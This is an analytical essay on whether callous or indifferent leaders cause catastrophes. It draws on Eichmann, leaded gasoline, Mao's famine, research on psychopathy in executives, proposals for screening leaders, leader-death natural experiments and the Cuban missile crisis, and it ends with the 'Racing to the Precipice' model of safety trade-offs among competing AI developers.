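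An essay in The American Interest (2014) argues that Arendt regarded Eichmann as a willing supporter of the regime and agreed that he should hang. It says she rejected the defense that he was a clerk following orders, although readers often think that is how she saw him. By thoughtlessness she meant that he could hardly ever see anything from another person's point of view. He described his time in Vienna, where he stripped Jews of their property and drove them out of the country, as a period when he and the Jews were "pulling together".

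Later evidence makes it difficult to see Eichmann as a man without convictions. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the historian Bettina Stangneth used his interviews in Argentina with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi. In 1957 he told Sassen that he regretted nothing and would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. David Cesarani had already documented Eichmann's antisemitism in a 2004 biography, as The Forward's *Arendt on Trial* points out. The historian Christopher Browning concluded that Arendt had understood an important concept but picked the wrong example.

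Arendt knew some of this, because *Life* magazine printed long extracts from the Sassen papers in 1960. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013), they were important to her understanding of Eichmann. Her defender in The American Interest argues that a committed ideologue can also be thoughtless, because he follows the logic of an idea without imagining the people it destroys. That may well describe Eichmann, but it makes him a fanatic. An indifferent person foresees deaths and doesn't much mind, whereas Eichmann told Sassen that he wanted more of them. He had reasons to perform both in 1957, when he was talking to fellow Nazis, and in 1961, when he was pleading for his life, but his energetic work during the war fits better with what he said in 1957.

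Arendt only partly supports the idea that anyone might do the same. She thought failing to stop and think was an ordinary part of daily life, but that Eichmann's remoteness from reality was "far from" commonplace. She objected when the psychologist Stanley Milgram used her phrase "the banality of evil" to describe volunteers in his experiments who obeyed orders to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. A business decision in which no one wanted the victims dead is a better test of whether ordinary indifference can damage a whole society.

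### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline made an engine quieter and more powerful. The historian William Kovarik writes in The Conversation that the company hurried the fuel to market as "Ethyl" despite the known dangers of lead.

The people in charge had specific warnings. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, then president of General Motors, wrote to his brother that tetraethyl lead was very poisonous if absorbed through the skin. That December the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the research, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He expected the amount of lead in an average street to be too small to detect. Within weeks he had to stop work because lead had affected his lungs.

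In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review of the medical evidence, while Kovarik counts six. Standard Oil at first suggested to reporters that overwork had driven the men insane. In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik reports that hundreds of refinery workers suffered lead poisoning and at least 17 died.

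Drivers and pedestrians would breathe far less lead than these workers, but they would breathe it for many years. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned engineers about this slow exposure in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public and the government noticed.

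The federal government held a conference on leaded gasoline on May 20, 1925. Everyone there agreed that the deaths in the factories had to stop, and the Ethyl company promised to act voluntarily to prevent them. The remaining question was whether the exhaust was dangerous. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive a "gift of God". Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, said that Ethyl would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Ethyl had suspended sales before the conference, and a committee of experts then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might reveal harm and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not fund the studies, and sales resumed.

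Under Kehoe's offer, which sounded reasonable, the public would bear the risk while scientists looked for proof. Slow poisoning can be demonstrated only after many people have absorbed the poison for years. The industry also paid for much of the research. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how companies financed sympathetic scientists, who became the guardians of the standards for judging lead's effects on health, and finds that fifty years passed before any challenge had influence. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits in 1972, it reversed the burden of proof. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency decided that the law allowed it to take prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm.

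Estimates of the damage are large but indirect. A 1985 study by the agency, cited by Type Investigations (2000), put American deaths from lead-related heart disease at up to 5,000 a year before the phase-out. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. They took blood-lead measurements from national health surveys, which began in 1976, and used records of leaded gasoline consumption to estimate children's exposure back to 1940. They calculated the IQ loss from the relation between blood lead and IQ found in earlier studies of children.

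The figures for children born before the surveys are extrapolations. Blood lead also comes from paint and water pipes, so gasoline did not cause the entire loss. The link between lead and IQ comes from observational studies of children who also differed in other ways, although researchers adjusted for many of those differences. Still, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that leaded gasoline at its peak raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

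After the first poisonings, the executives plainly foresaw danger to their workers. They knew of a risk to the public but may have sincerely believed that exhaust would spread the lead too thinly to hurt anyone. That belief would protect them from a charge of willful blindness, but it is a weaker defense against a charge of recklessness or indifference, because Midgley admitted that he had no data and the company sold the fuel anyway. General Motors did commission tests from the US Bureau of Mines, but the agreement eventually gave Ethyl approval over what the bureau published.

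Their best defense is that the risk served a good purpose, since engineers feared that oil would run short and better fuel allowed more efficient engines. That defense holds only if there was no safer way to get the same benefit. *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded gasoline and its alternatives, records that in 1920 Midgley himself had patented an anti-knock blend containing alcohol. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician, said in the 1920s that there were thousands of better things than lead to put in gasoline. Executives nevertheless claimed there was no alternative.

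Even without foreseeing the loss of 824 million IQ points, an executive who gave proper weight to the harm could have delayed sales until independent scientists had tested the exhaust over a long period. He could have sold an alcohol blend in the meantime, though this would have been less profitable because tetraethyl lead worked in tiny amounts and the company controlled the patents.

### The Great Leap Forward

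Unlike company leaders, who can count on their accountants, Mao Zedong received much of his information from officials who were afraid to tell him the truth. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests, the state collected grain based on those reports, and villagers starved. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

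Bad news still reached Mao. In late 1958 he read about deaths in Yunnan province from edema, a swelling that severe hunger can cause. In April 1959 he wrote a heading for a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had nothing to eat, and circulated it. He blamed part of the shortage on peasants hiding grain, but he also lowered some targets that spring and told local officials to stop exaggerating.

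That changed in July 1959 at a party conference in Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticizing the campaign's failures. Mao distributed the letter, denounced Peng and had him dismissed. The party then hunted for others who shared Peng's views, and officials everywhere learned to keep quiet about hunger. Although the harvest was smaller in 1959 than in 1958, the state collected more grain and exported over four million tonnes. The leadership did not order a general retreat from the campaign until November 1960, after reports of mass death in Henan province.

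Historians disagree about what Mao meant by a remark he made in March 1959, before the Lushan conference. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), quotes him telling a meeting in Shanghai that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter treats this as a comment on the famine, but Anthony Garnaut argued in *Hard facts and half-truths* (2013) that Mao was talking about industrial projects. China had started more of them than it could properly supply, and Mao wanted to cut some so that the rest could be finished. On that reading, the people in the remark stood for projects. Dikötter also reports Mao as saying that people would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the grain, which could have been a demand for that much or a limit on how much to take.

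If Garnaut is right, the most quoted evidence of Mao's callousness shows nothing about his attitude to the famine, but the case against him doesn't depend on it. Thomas Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) separates the months before Lushan, when Mao recognized problems and tried to moderate the campaign, from the period afterward, when he willfully pressed on. Before Lushan, he might have believed he was correcting the errors. By the autumn, he had known about widespread hunger for months and had punished the most senior man to warn him.

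Mao knew that many people were already hungry and made it dangerous to tell him more, though he may not have foreseen tens of millions of deaths. He may have been protecting his position, acting on faith in the campaign, or both, so the famine isn't a pure case of indifference. A leader who gave the hunger proper weight would have cut grain collections, stopped exports and protected people who reported shortages. China had the means to do this, since the government reduced its demands after 1960 and began importing grain in 1961.

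### Ordinary failings in powerful positions

Mao had a report in front of him that millions had no food. The risk from leaded exhaust, like many technological dangers, was more distant, and experts disputed it. Most people ignore such risks. They put off medical tests and buy products without asking who might suffer from them. It can therefore seem unfair to accuse an executive of a special vice for doing the same.

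People have disagreed about how to judge those at AI companies who refuse to engage seriously with warnings. Some consider this a real character flaw, but one that most people would have in the same job. Others reply that most people do not work at AI companies or spend their careers pursuing that much influence over others, and that anyone clever and determined enough to seek such power has a duty to find out how using it could affect others.

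A simple calculation supports the stricter duty. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *N* the number of people it would then harm, and *r* the chance that an inquiry would reveal the harm and prevent it. On average an inquiry protects

$$p \times r \times N$$

people. Suppose the head of a company sees a 2 percent chance that a new fuel will harm a million people, and a year of testing has an even chance of preventing this. The testing protects 10,000 people on average, which would justify a great deal of expense. A motorist who buys one ten-millionth of the fuel has the same evidence, but if he investigates and stops buying, he protects only a thousandth of a person on average. He can reasonably leave the matter to someone else. The executive can't, because he is the person to whom everyone else has left it.

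The law already takes account of position to some extent, because the *Model Penal Code* standard for negligence depends on the person's situation. The head of a chemical company should be compared with a careful head of a chemical company. Leaders also usually seek their posts, which matters because someone who wants control over a dangerous technology but doesn't want to study the danger could have left the job to someone else.

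The duty has limits because leaders hear many alarms, most of them false, and one who investigated every alarm thoroughly would never decide anything. In the calculation, a far-fetched warning has a very small *p*, and a question that no available test could answer has a very small *r*. General Motors had neither excuse in 1922, because lead was a familiar poison, the Surgeon General had asked about it, and researchers could have measured the exhaust.

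The reply supports the claim that indifferent leaders deserve blame better than the claim that they make a difference. If most people would neglect a distant risk once they had power, most of the available replacements would have neglected it too. Indifference looks more important than cruelty because it is so common, but this also makes it harder to prevent by choosing better people.

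## How often such people reach power and whether they can be screened out

Cruel and callous people are rarer than indifferent ones, so choosing leaders more carefully might work better against them than against the indifferent. That depends on how often cruel and callous people come to power now and whether anyone could recognize them beforehand.

### How common the traits are

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend heavily on how psychopathy is measured. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, which pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults from Western countries and put the rate at 4.5 percent. Studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised found a rate of only 1.2 percent. Critics say this checklist puts too much weight on criminal behavior. If they are right, it will miss callous people who obey the law. Estimates for narcissistic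 personality disorder vary even more. In one survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 percent had the disorder when the definition required at least one symptom to cause problems in their lives, but only 1 percent had it when every symptom had to.

People can be callous without having a disorder. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor, the proposed common core of the dark traits. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some respondents may have been joking or thinking of one particular enemy, but people probably have more reason to hide such feelings than to invent them.

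None of these figures is for leaders. Sanz-García and colleagues found a rate of 12.9 percent in samples from certain professional groups that included managers and executives but also other professionals.

### Executives and politicians

In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) studied 203 managers and professionals in the United States whom seven companies had picked for management training. Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each person on the psychopathy checklist, using his own meetings with them, his observations of them at work, and conversations with their supervisors, peers and subordinates. Scores run from 0 to 40, and researchers commonly treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. Eight people (3.9 percent) reached it, compared with about 15 percent of male offenders.

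Most of the others scored very low, with 80 percent of the sample getting between 0 and 3 points. To compare the sample with the general public, Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to their equivalents on a shorter version of the checklist. The corporate average was slightly lower than that of a large community sample (2.17 against 2.67), but 3 percent of the corporate group reached the equivalent of the threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of the community sample.

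That is a fifteenfold difference, but it rests on eight people out of 203. Even in a random sample, that count would be compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 8 percent, and this sample was not random. Babiak also did all the scoring, though he discussed some scores with Hare. The community sample had taken the shorter test directly, whereas the corporate scores were converted to its scale.

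Psychopathy scores in the study had almost no correlation with rank (0.02), which counts against the idea that psychopathy helps people get promoted. Still, the nine highest scorers included two vice presidents and two directors. Colleagues tended to rate high scorers as better communicators (0.33) but much worse team players (−0.71). The team-player correlation may be partly due to counting the same opinions twice, because Babiak had talked to colleagues before he scored anyone.

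Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and tended to be slightly less effective in the job. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that they had found "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms added that the results differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while raters judged women with the same tendencies to be less effective.

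Even the weak link may have little to do with callousness. Psychologists who study psychopathy at work often divide it into boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and a bold person need not be unkind. In *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, Smith (2013) studied 312 people and found that boldness was associated with leadership activity but meanness and disinhibition were not. Narcissism seems to follow a similar pattern. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders, but that their extraversion can explain this. If boards and voters are picking people for being bold and outgoing, they will pick some callous people too, but not for their callousness.

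Politicians may differ from managers. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a short Dark Factor questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The gap is substantial, and candidates had more reason than students to give flattering answers. But students are a poor comparison group because they differ from candidates in age and much else. Party members of the same age who never ran for office would be a better one.

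Studies of autocrats usually have to rely on outsiders' opinions. Althaus and Baumann cite Nai and Toros (2020), a study in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher than the average politician on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Many of those politicians had won a majority of votes. Althaus and Baumann warn that the experts may have been biased. As with historical rulers, the ratings may partly reflect what the politicians did in office.

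### Small correlations and extreme people

A weak correlation can still matter, because selection changes the extremes of a group much more than its average. Suppose that callousness follows a bell curve and has a correlation *r* of 0.1 with whatever gets people to the top. (Both are assumptions, and 0.1 is not an estimate from any of the studies above.) Callousness then accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in who succeeds. If leaders are on average *i* standard deviations above everyone else in what gets people to the top, their callousness will be higher by

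$$r \times i$$

standard deviations. For leaders who are the top 1 percent, *i* is about 2.7, so the difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The table gives the result for them and for leaders who are one in a million.

| | General population | Leaders who are 1 in 100 | Leaders who are 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| More callous than the average person | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| As callous as the worst thousandth of the population | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 in 1,000 | 4.6 in 1,000 |

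Extremely callous people would be more than twice as common among these leaders as among other people, and more than four times as common at the very top, though someone meeting a group of these leaders would notice nothing odd. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an online survey of 3,388 people, also found mostly small associations and noted that small effects can matter across a population.

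The bell curve may exaggerate how often such people reach power. Landay and Harms found signs that leaders do best with a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies, and impulsiveness makes power harder to win. If the people who choose leaders tolerate some callousness but reject extreme callousness, the most dangerous people could be rarer among leaders than in the population. A study with eight high scorers is too small to show whether this happens.

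The number of leaders also counts. Assume that 4 percent of leaders are dangerous and that 20 of them, chosen independently, each control a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56$$

or about 56 percent. The assumed 4 percent is close to Babiak's figure, but a high score on a checklist doesn't make someone a danger to society. With 2 percent the answer would be 33 percent, and with 8 percent it would be 81. The leaders may not be independent either. If the same few investors picked all 20 for the same qualities, the bad choices would tend to come together, so that there would more often be none at all and occasionally a great many.

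### Seeking power and being changed by it

Leaders could be more callous than other people because callous people seek and win power, or because power makes people callous. Screening at appointment would address only the first cause, since even a perfect test would pass people who became callous later.

Most studies can't show whether narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy help people gain power or whether power brings out these traits, because they measure people once, after some of them already have power. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis of research on these traits, criticized the field for this and for relying on people's descriptions of themselves. It recommended following people over time and also asking those who know them. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a later review of workplace research, reported that very few studies had used experiments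 or followed people over time.

There is reasonable evidence that people with dark traits want power more than others do. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study in which all four traits were associated with a stronger motivation to attain power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. Whether such people get power seems to depend on the circumstances. Narcissists make a good first impression that can wear off, which helps them more in a job interview than among people who have known them for years. Political upheaval may favor the ruthless, and *What is malevolence?* suggests that some places, such as North Korea, might select so strongly for malevolence that how common it is in the population barely matters.

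*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports a meta-analysis in which psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. This may be because callous people are better at getting appointed than at winning their colleagues' loyalty.

A society could avoid selecting for ambition by choosing its leaders by lot or by inheritance. Althaus and Baumann observe that such leaders would be as likely to be malevolent as the average person. That is better than a contest that favors ruthless people, but a good selection procedure would do better still, and they think democracies plausibly have one.

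Researchers can test whether power corrupts by assigning it themselves, so that ambition doesn't affect who gets it. Althaus and Baumann cite an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues (2015), *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, as evidence that power corrupts. As its title indicates, the effect depended on the leader's testosterone as well as on power. Selection and corruption may therefore work together, with the same office changing some people's conduct more than others'. Cislak and colleagues (2018), whom Althaus and Baumann also cite, concluded that power corrupts but control does not. High positions bring both, so comparing people in high and low positions would not separate their effects.

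Findings like these need to be replicated independently before anyone bases a policy on them, especially one involving hormones. They also provide little evidence about a head of government who has spent ten years among people afraid to contradict him. There is little long-term evidence, and it is hard to interpret. *What is malevolence?* mentions a study that followed 1,526 people and found a weak positive correlation between narcissism and supervising others at work, but the participants rated themselves.

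If ordinary companies strongly favored psychopathic people for promotion, or if gaining power made managers much more psychopathic, senior managers should score higher on psychopathy than junior ones. Babiak and colleagues found no such difference, but the companies they studied had already singled out everyone in the sample as promising, which may have hidden one.

### What a test would have to achieve

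Suppose again that 4 percent of candidates for powerful jobs are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, the test would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous ones and 96 of the 960 harmless ones. Only 32 of the 128 people flagged, or 25 percent, would be dangerous.

No court could convict people on such evidence, but nobody has a right to run a nuclear power or a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time). The candidates who pass the screening matter most to everyone else. Of these 872, 8 are dangerous, which is less than 1 percent. If all 20 leaders in the earlier example came from this group, the chance that at least one was dangerous would fall from 56 percent to about 17 percent.

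Adding a second test and excluding only people who fail both could spare most of the harmless ones. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 73 percent of those who failed both would be dangerous. But this would also let through more of the dangerous people, because 14 of the 40 would pass at least one test. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a charming liar who fools one interviewer will probably fool the next.

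These estimates assume that the test catches 80 percent of dangerous candidates, but callous people with good self-control are the most likely to pass it. If the test caught only 20 percent, the chance of having at least one dangerous person among the 20 leaders would fall from 56 to 52 percent, and the test would still wrongly flag 96 harmless people in every thousand candidates. It could also do harm by reassuring people about those who passed.

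### Questionnaires, colleagues and brain scans

Questionnaires work least well where screening matters most, because a candidate for high office can easily see how to answer an item about enjoying other people's suffering. *What is malevolence?* describes self-reports as nearly useless for finding the most malevolent people in such settings. Interviews have the same weakness. Psychologists have tried performance tests that conceal which trait they measure, but Althaus and Baumann concluded from a quick look at the literature that the few existing tests seem to have low validity.

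Former colleagues are harder to fool because they have seen how the candidate behaves when he has nothing to gain from kindness. Drawing on the 2019 meta-analysis, Landay recommended asking a candidate's peers, subordinates and supervisors about him before promoting him (Medical Xpress, 2018). There is some evidence that subordinates notice the relevant traits. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, employees who rated their managers as meaner also reported more abusive leadership, although the same employees supplied both ratings. Employees who rated their managers as bolder reported less abuse, so a useful feedback form would have to ask about boldness and meanness separately.

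Candidates should not choose who is asked about them, because a manipulative person can pick admirers. In the companies Babiak studied, participants usually picked their own raters. Althaus and Baumann add that a manipulative candidate could charm or bribe old friends, but they think extensive background checks, perhaps by private investigators, would help. They also think political campaigns already expose some past misconduct.

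Brain measures might be the hardest to fake. Althaus and Baumann imagine a scan that would show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of another creature in pain. Researchers would have to develop such a test on diagnosed psychopaths, so it might miss the self-controlled people who escape diagnosis. Neuroscience studies are often too small to give results that others can reproduce. A person can also feel nothing at the sight of pain and still treat people decently on principle, so it is unfair to judge him by a scan when his conduct is on record.

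Societies already accept intrusive checks on people who could do great damage. People who handle nuclear weapons have to pass reliability checks. Babiak and colleagues mention that organizations that normally avoid testing for psychological disorders make exceptions for police officers, firefighters and nuclear power plant operators. An American top-secret clearance can involve interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbors, a review of psychiatric records, and sometimes a polygraph. But governments examine technicians more closely than the leaders who give the orders, since most elected and appointed government positions require no personality test.

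Applying these checks to leaders would not be simple. A technician's employer can refuse to clear him, but a president answers to voters and a founder may control his own board. Clearances are also designed mainly to establish whether someone will keep secrets, which a callous person may do very well.

### Objections to screening

Governments could use a test to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Even without one, adversaries of Péter Magyar, a Hungarian opposition figure, have portrayed him in psychiatric language to deny him legitimacy (Metz 2025). Althaus and Baumann concede that a reliable test could be misused, like any technology, but they argue that its absence also protects bad leaders. Anyone who calls a rising politician malevolent today can be dismissed as a slanderer, and partisans readily think the worst of the other side and the best of their own. A trusted measure could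 have confirmed private suspicions about Hitler, Stalin and Mao and let everyone know that others knew too, which would have made it easier to act.

This answer works only if the public has good reason to trust the people who run the test. An independent body might earn that trust in a stable democracy. But a ruler who controls the laboratory will ensure that he passes and his rivals fail, so the test would help least in the countries with the most dangerous leaders.

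Another objection is that screening discriminates against people for traits they were born with and can't change. Althaus and Baumann reply that existing selection procedures already favor innate traits such as intelligence. But employers can usually show that a job requires intelligence, while nobody has shown as clearly that dark traits lead to catastrophic decisions. Judging candidates by how they have treated people avoids most of this objection.

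Althaus and Baumann respond to the worry about errors by arguing that the stakes justify strict standards for a few very powerful positions, as they do for security clearances, and that honest candidates have an incentive to prove they can be trusted. This is persuasive for a handful of jobs, but it would be much less so if personality tests spread to ordinary work, a risk they acknowledge.

Voters and employers may not want to test candidates for malevolent traits. Althaus and Baumann fear that some voters prefer leaders who are at least moderately malevolent, and that ruthlessness can benefit a company in negotiations. Studies of ordinary work offer little support for the second concern. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Roth and Klehe, covering 166 samples and 49,350 people, in which psychopathic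 traits were associated with worse performance. Employers may still go by appearances. The companies Babiak studied already had poor appraisals and bad reports from colleagues on most of their high scorers for psychopathic traits, but had still invited them into leadership training.

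## Whether a better leader would have acted differently

The third premise of the case against bad leaders is that a better person would have decided differently. This is hard to test because leaders seldom change by chance. Voters tend to reelect incumbents during booms, for example, and coups are rarer when an economy is growing fast. When growth and leadership change together, the change in growth may therefore have caused the change in leadership, rather than resulted from it.

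### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying national leaders who died of illness or in accidents. A heart attack or a plane crash can end a leader's rule in good times or bad, so these deaths provide a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher changes the leader. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country, and checked that recent economic growth did not predict the deaths.

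Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Illness or accidents killed 77 of them in office, and Jones and Olken could use 57 of those deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth changed more at these moments than it usually did in the same country, with a variance 31 percent higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. When they moved every death back five years as a check, the effect disappeared.

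From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better for growth than about five leaders in six, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years that would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because even if leaders made no difference, changes this large would turn up about 6 percent of the time by one of their statistical tests and 2 percent by the other.

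The effect seems to come from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats the estimate rose to 2.1 points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was clearest for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise when a leader died. Jones and Olken point out that democratic limits might have stopped Samora Machel from wrecking Mozambique's economy, but might also have stopped Deng Xiaoping from reforming China's.

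Jones and Olken compared each leader with their actual successor, so they would have found no effect if successive leaders had been alike, even if leaders greatly influenced growth.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached almost the same estimate using a different method. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders a thousand times and found that the real order fitted the growth figures better than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Like Jones and Olken, they found little sign of leader effects in democracies, though they suggest that democracies may choose leaders of more even quality. They also cite a conflicting finding by Easterly and Pennings that leaders' contributions varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings add that few individual leaders have a statistically significant effect on growth,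 so it is hard to know which leaders improved it.

The results are weaker for companies. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance, measured by things like cash flow and return on assets. That does not rule out an influence on safety, because a decision to release a dangerous product may hardly affect that year's accounts.

### Successful and failed assassinations

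In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), a draft of a paper published in 2009, Jones and Olken found a way to use assassinations as evidence after all. Attempts on a leader's life are more common in troubled times, but once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders.

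Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives back to 1875 and found 298 assassination attempts on leaders, 59 of them fatal. They compared the deaths with the narrow escapes in the 251 cases where the attacker used the weapon. Killing an autocrat made a transition to democracy 13 percentage points more likely than failing to kill him. It also made later changes of leader 19 points more likely to follow legal procedures. Killing a democratic leader had neither effect. Some of the gap could come from surviving autocrats cracking down, but a further, more speculative analysis suggested that the deaths accounted for most of it.

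War is closer to catastrophe than slow growth is, but there is much less evidence that leaders influence it. The success or failure of an assassination attempt had no effect on whether new wars began. Smaller conflicts seemed to intensify after a leader's death, and there was weak evidence that large ones ended sooner. The 2005 study found no unusual changes in conflict after leaders died from natural causes or accidents. But wars are rare, and Jones and Olken warned that their sample might be too small to reveal an effect. Society-wide catastrophes are much rarer than wars, so no study of this kind could measure how much leaders affect them.

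Neither study measured character. Machel nationalized all private land in Mozambique, and his successor moved toward free markets, but the two men could have been equally conscientious and disagreed about economics. A leader can also slow growth through illness, poor advisers or incompetence. The deaths are therefore good evidence that one person can change a country's course where few others can stop him, but they cannot show how often his morals are the reason.

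### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urged him to bomb the sites. He ordered a naval blockade instead and negotiated with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

Fidel Castro, whose country would have been the battlefield in a war, wanted Khrushchev to be ready to go much further. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, published by the Kennedy presidential library, he told Khrushchev on October 26 that he expected an American attack within one to three days. He thought an air raid was more likely than an invasion, but wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

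Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a Soviet nuclear first strike. When the letters became public, UPI (1990) reported that he had rejected it because it would start a thermonuclear war. On October 28 he told Castro that Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and that the settlement would protect the island (*Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*).

Castro did not ask for an immediate attack in his letter, and Deseret News' *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990) took it as evidence in his favor. But he did ask the Soviet Union not to let the Americans strike first if they invaded Cuba, which implies using nuclear weapons before the Americans had.

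These men wanted different things, so it plausibly mattered who made the decisions. But they differed in position as well as character. Castro faced the possible occupation of his country. The Joint Chiefs' job was to recommend military options, and a general who became president might have grown more cautious once the final decision was his. Khrushchev caused the crisis by sending the missiles and later agreed to withdraw them, though his character had not changed.

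It is harder still to show that the disagreements were moral. Imagine two advisers who care equally about everyone a nuclear war would kill, and who both see a 5 percent risk of war if the missiles stay. One thinks bombing them carries a 2 percent risk and favors it, while the other puts that risk at 20 percent and opposes it. They differ only in their judgment of the risk. Their difference would be moral if they agreed about the odds and still wanted different things, for instance because one of them counted only his own country's dead. The real advisers judged the odds without knowing an important fact, that Soviet troops in Cuba already had battlefield nuclear weapons.

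Castro's letter also rests on a judgment, that the Americans might follow an invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. If he was right, waiting would not have saved anyone. But he had misread his ally. According to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, he said at a conference in 1992 that he had taken an earlier letter from Khrushchev to mean war and could not conceive of a retreat. He called his proposal harsh and terrible, and in the translation printed by the Los Angeles Times (1990) he justified it by the danger to humanity. He never mentioned the American civilians who would have died, but in a short letter written under threat of invasion, that omission is weak evidence of indifference.

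The missile crisis is therefore evidence that a different leader might have acted differently. It is weaker evidence that a morally worse leader would have.

### A race between teams that fear disaster

Kennedy and Khrushchev could each slow down without giving the other a decisive victory. Developers of a powerful technology may not have that choice if the first to finish gains a lasting advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race to build the first powerful AI. It is the clearest statement of the structural objection because none of the competitors in the model wants a disaster.

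Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

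Suppose there are two teams, A and B, which know each other's capabilities, and A is ahead by *d*. If A chooses a safety level of *s*, B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to B, because that is B's chance of succeeding. Letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because A succeeds with probability *s* and B values that success at 1 − *e*. B has no reason to overtake as long as

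$$s(1-e) \ge s-d, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{d}{e}$$

A wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

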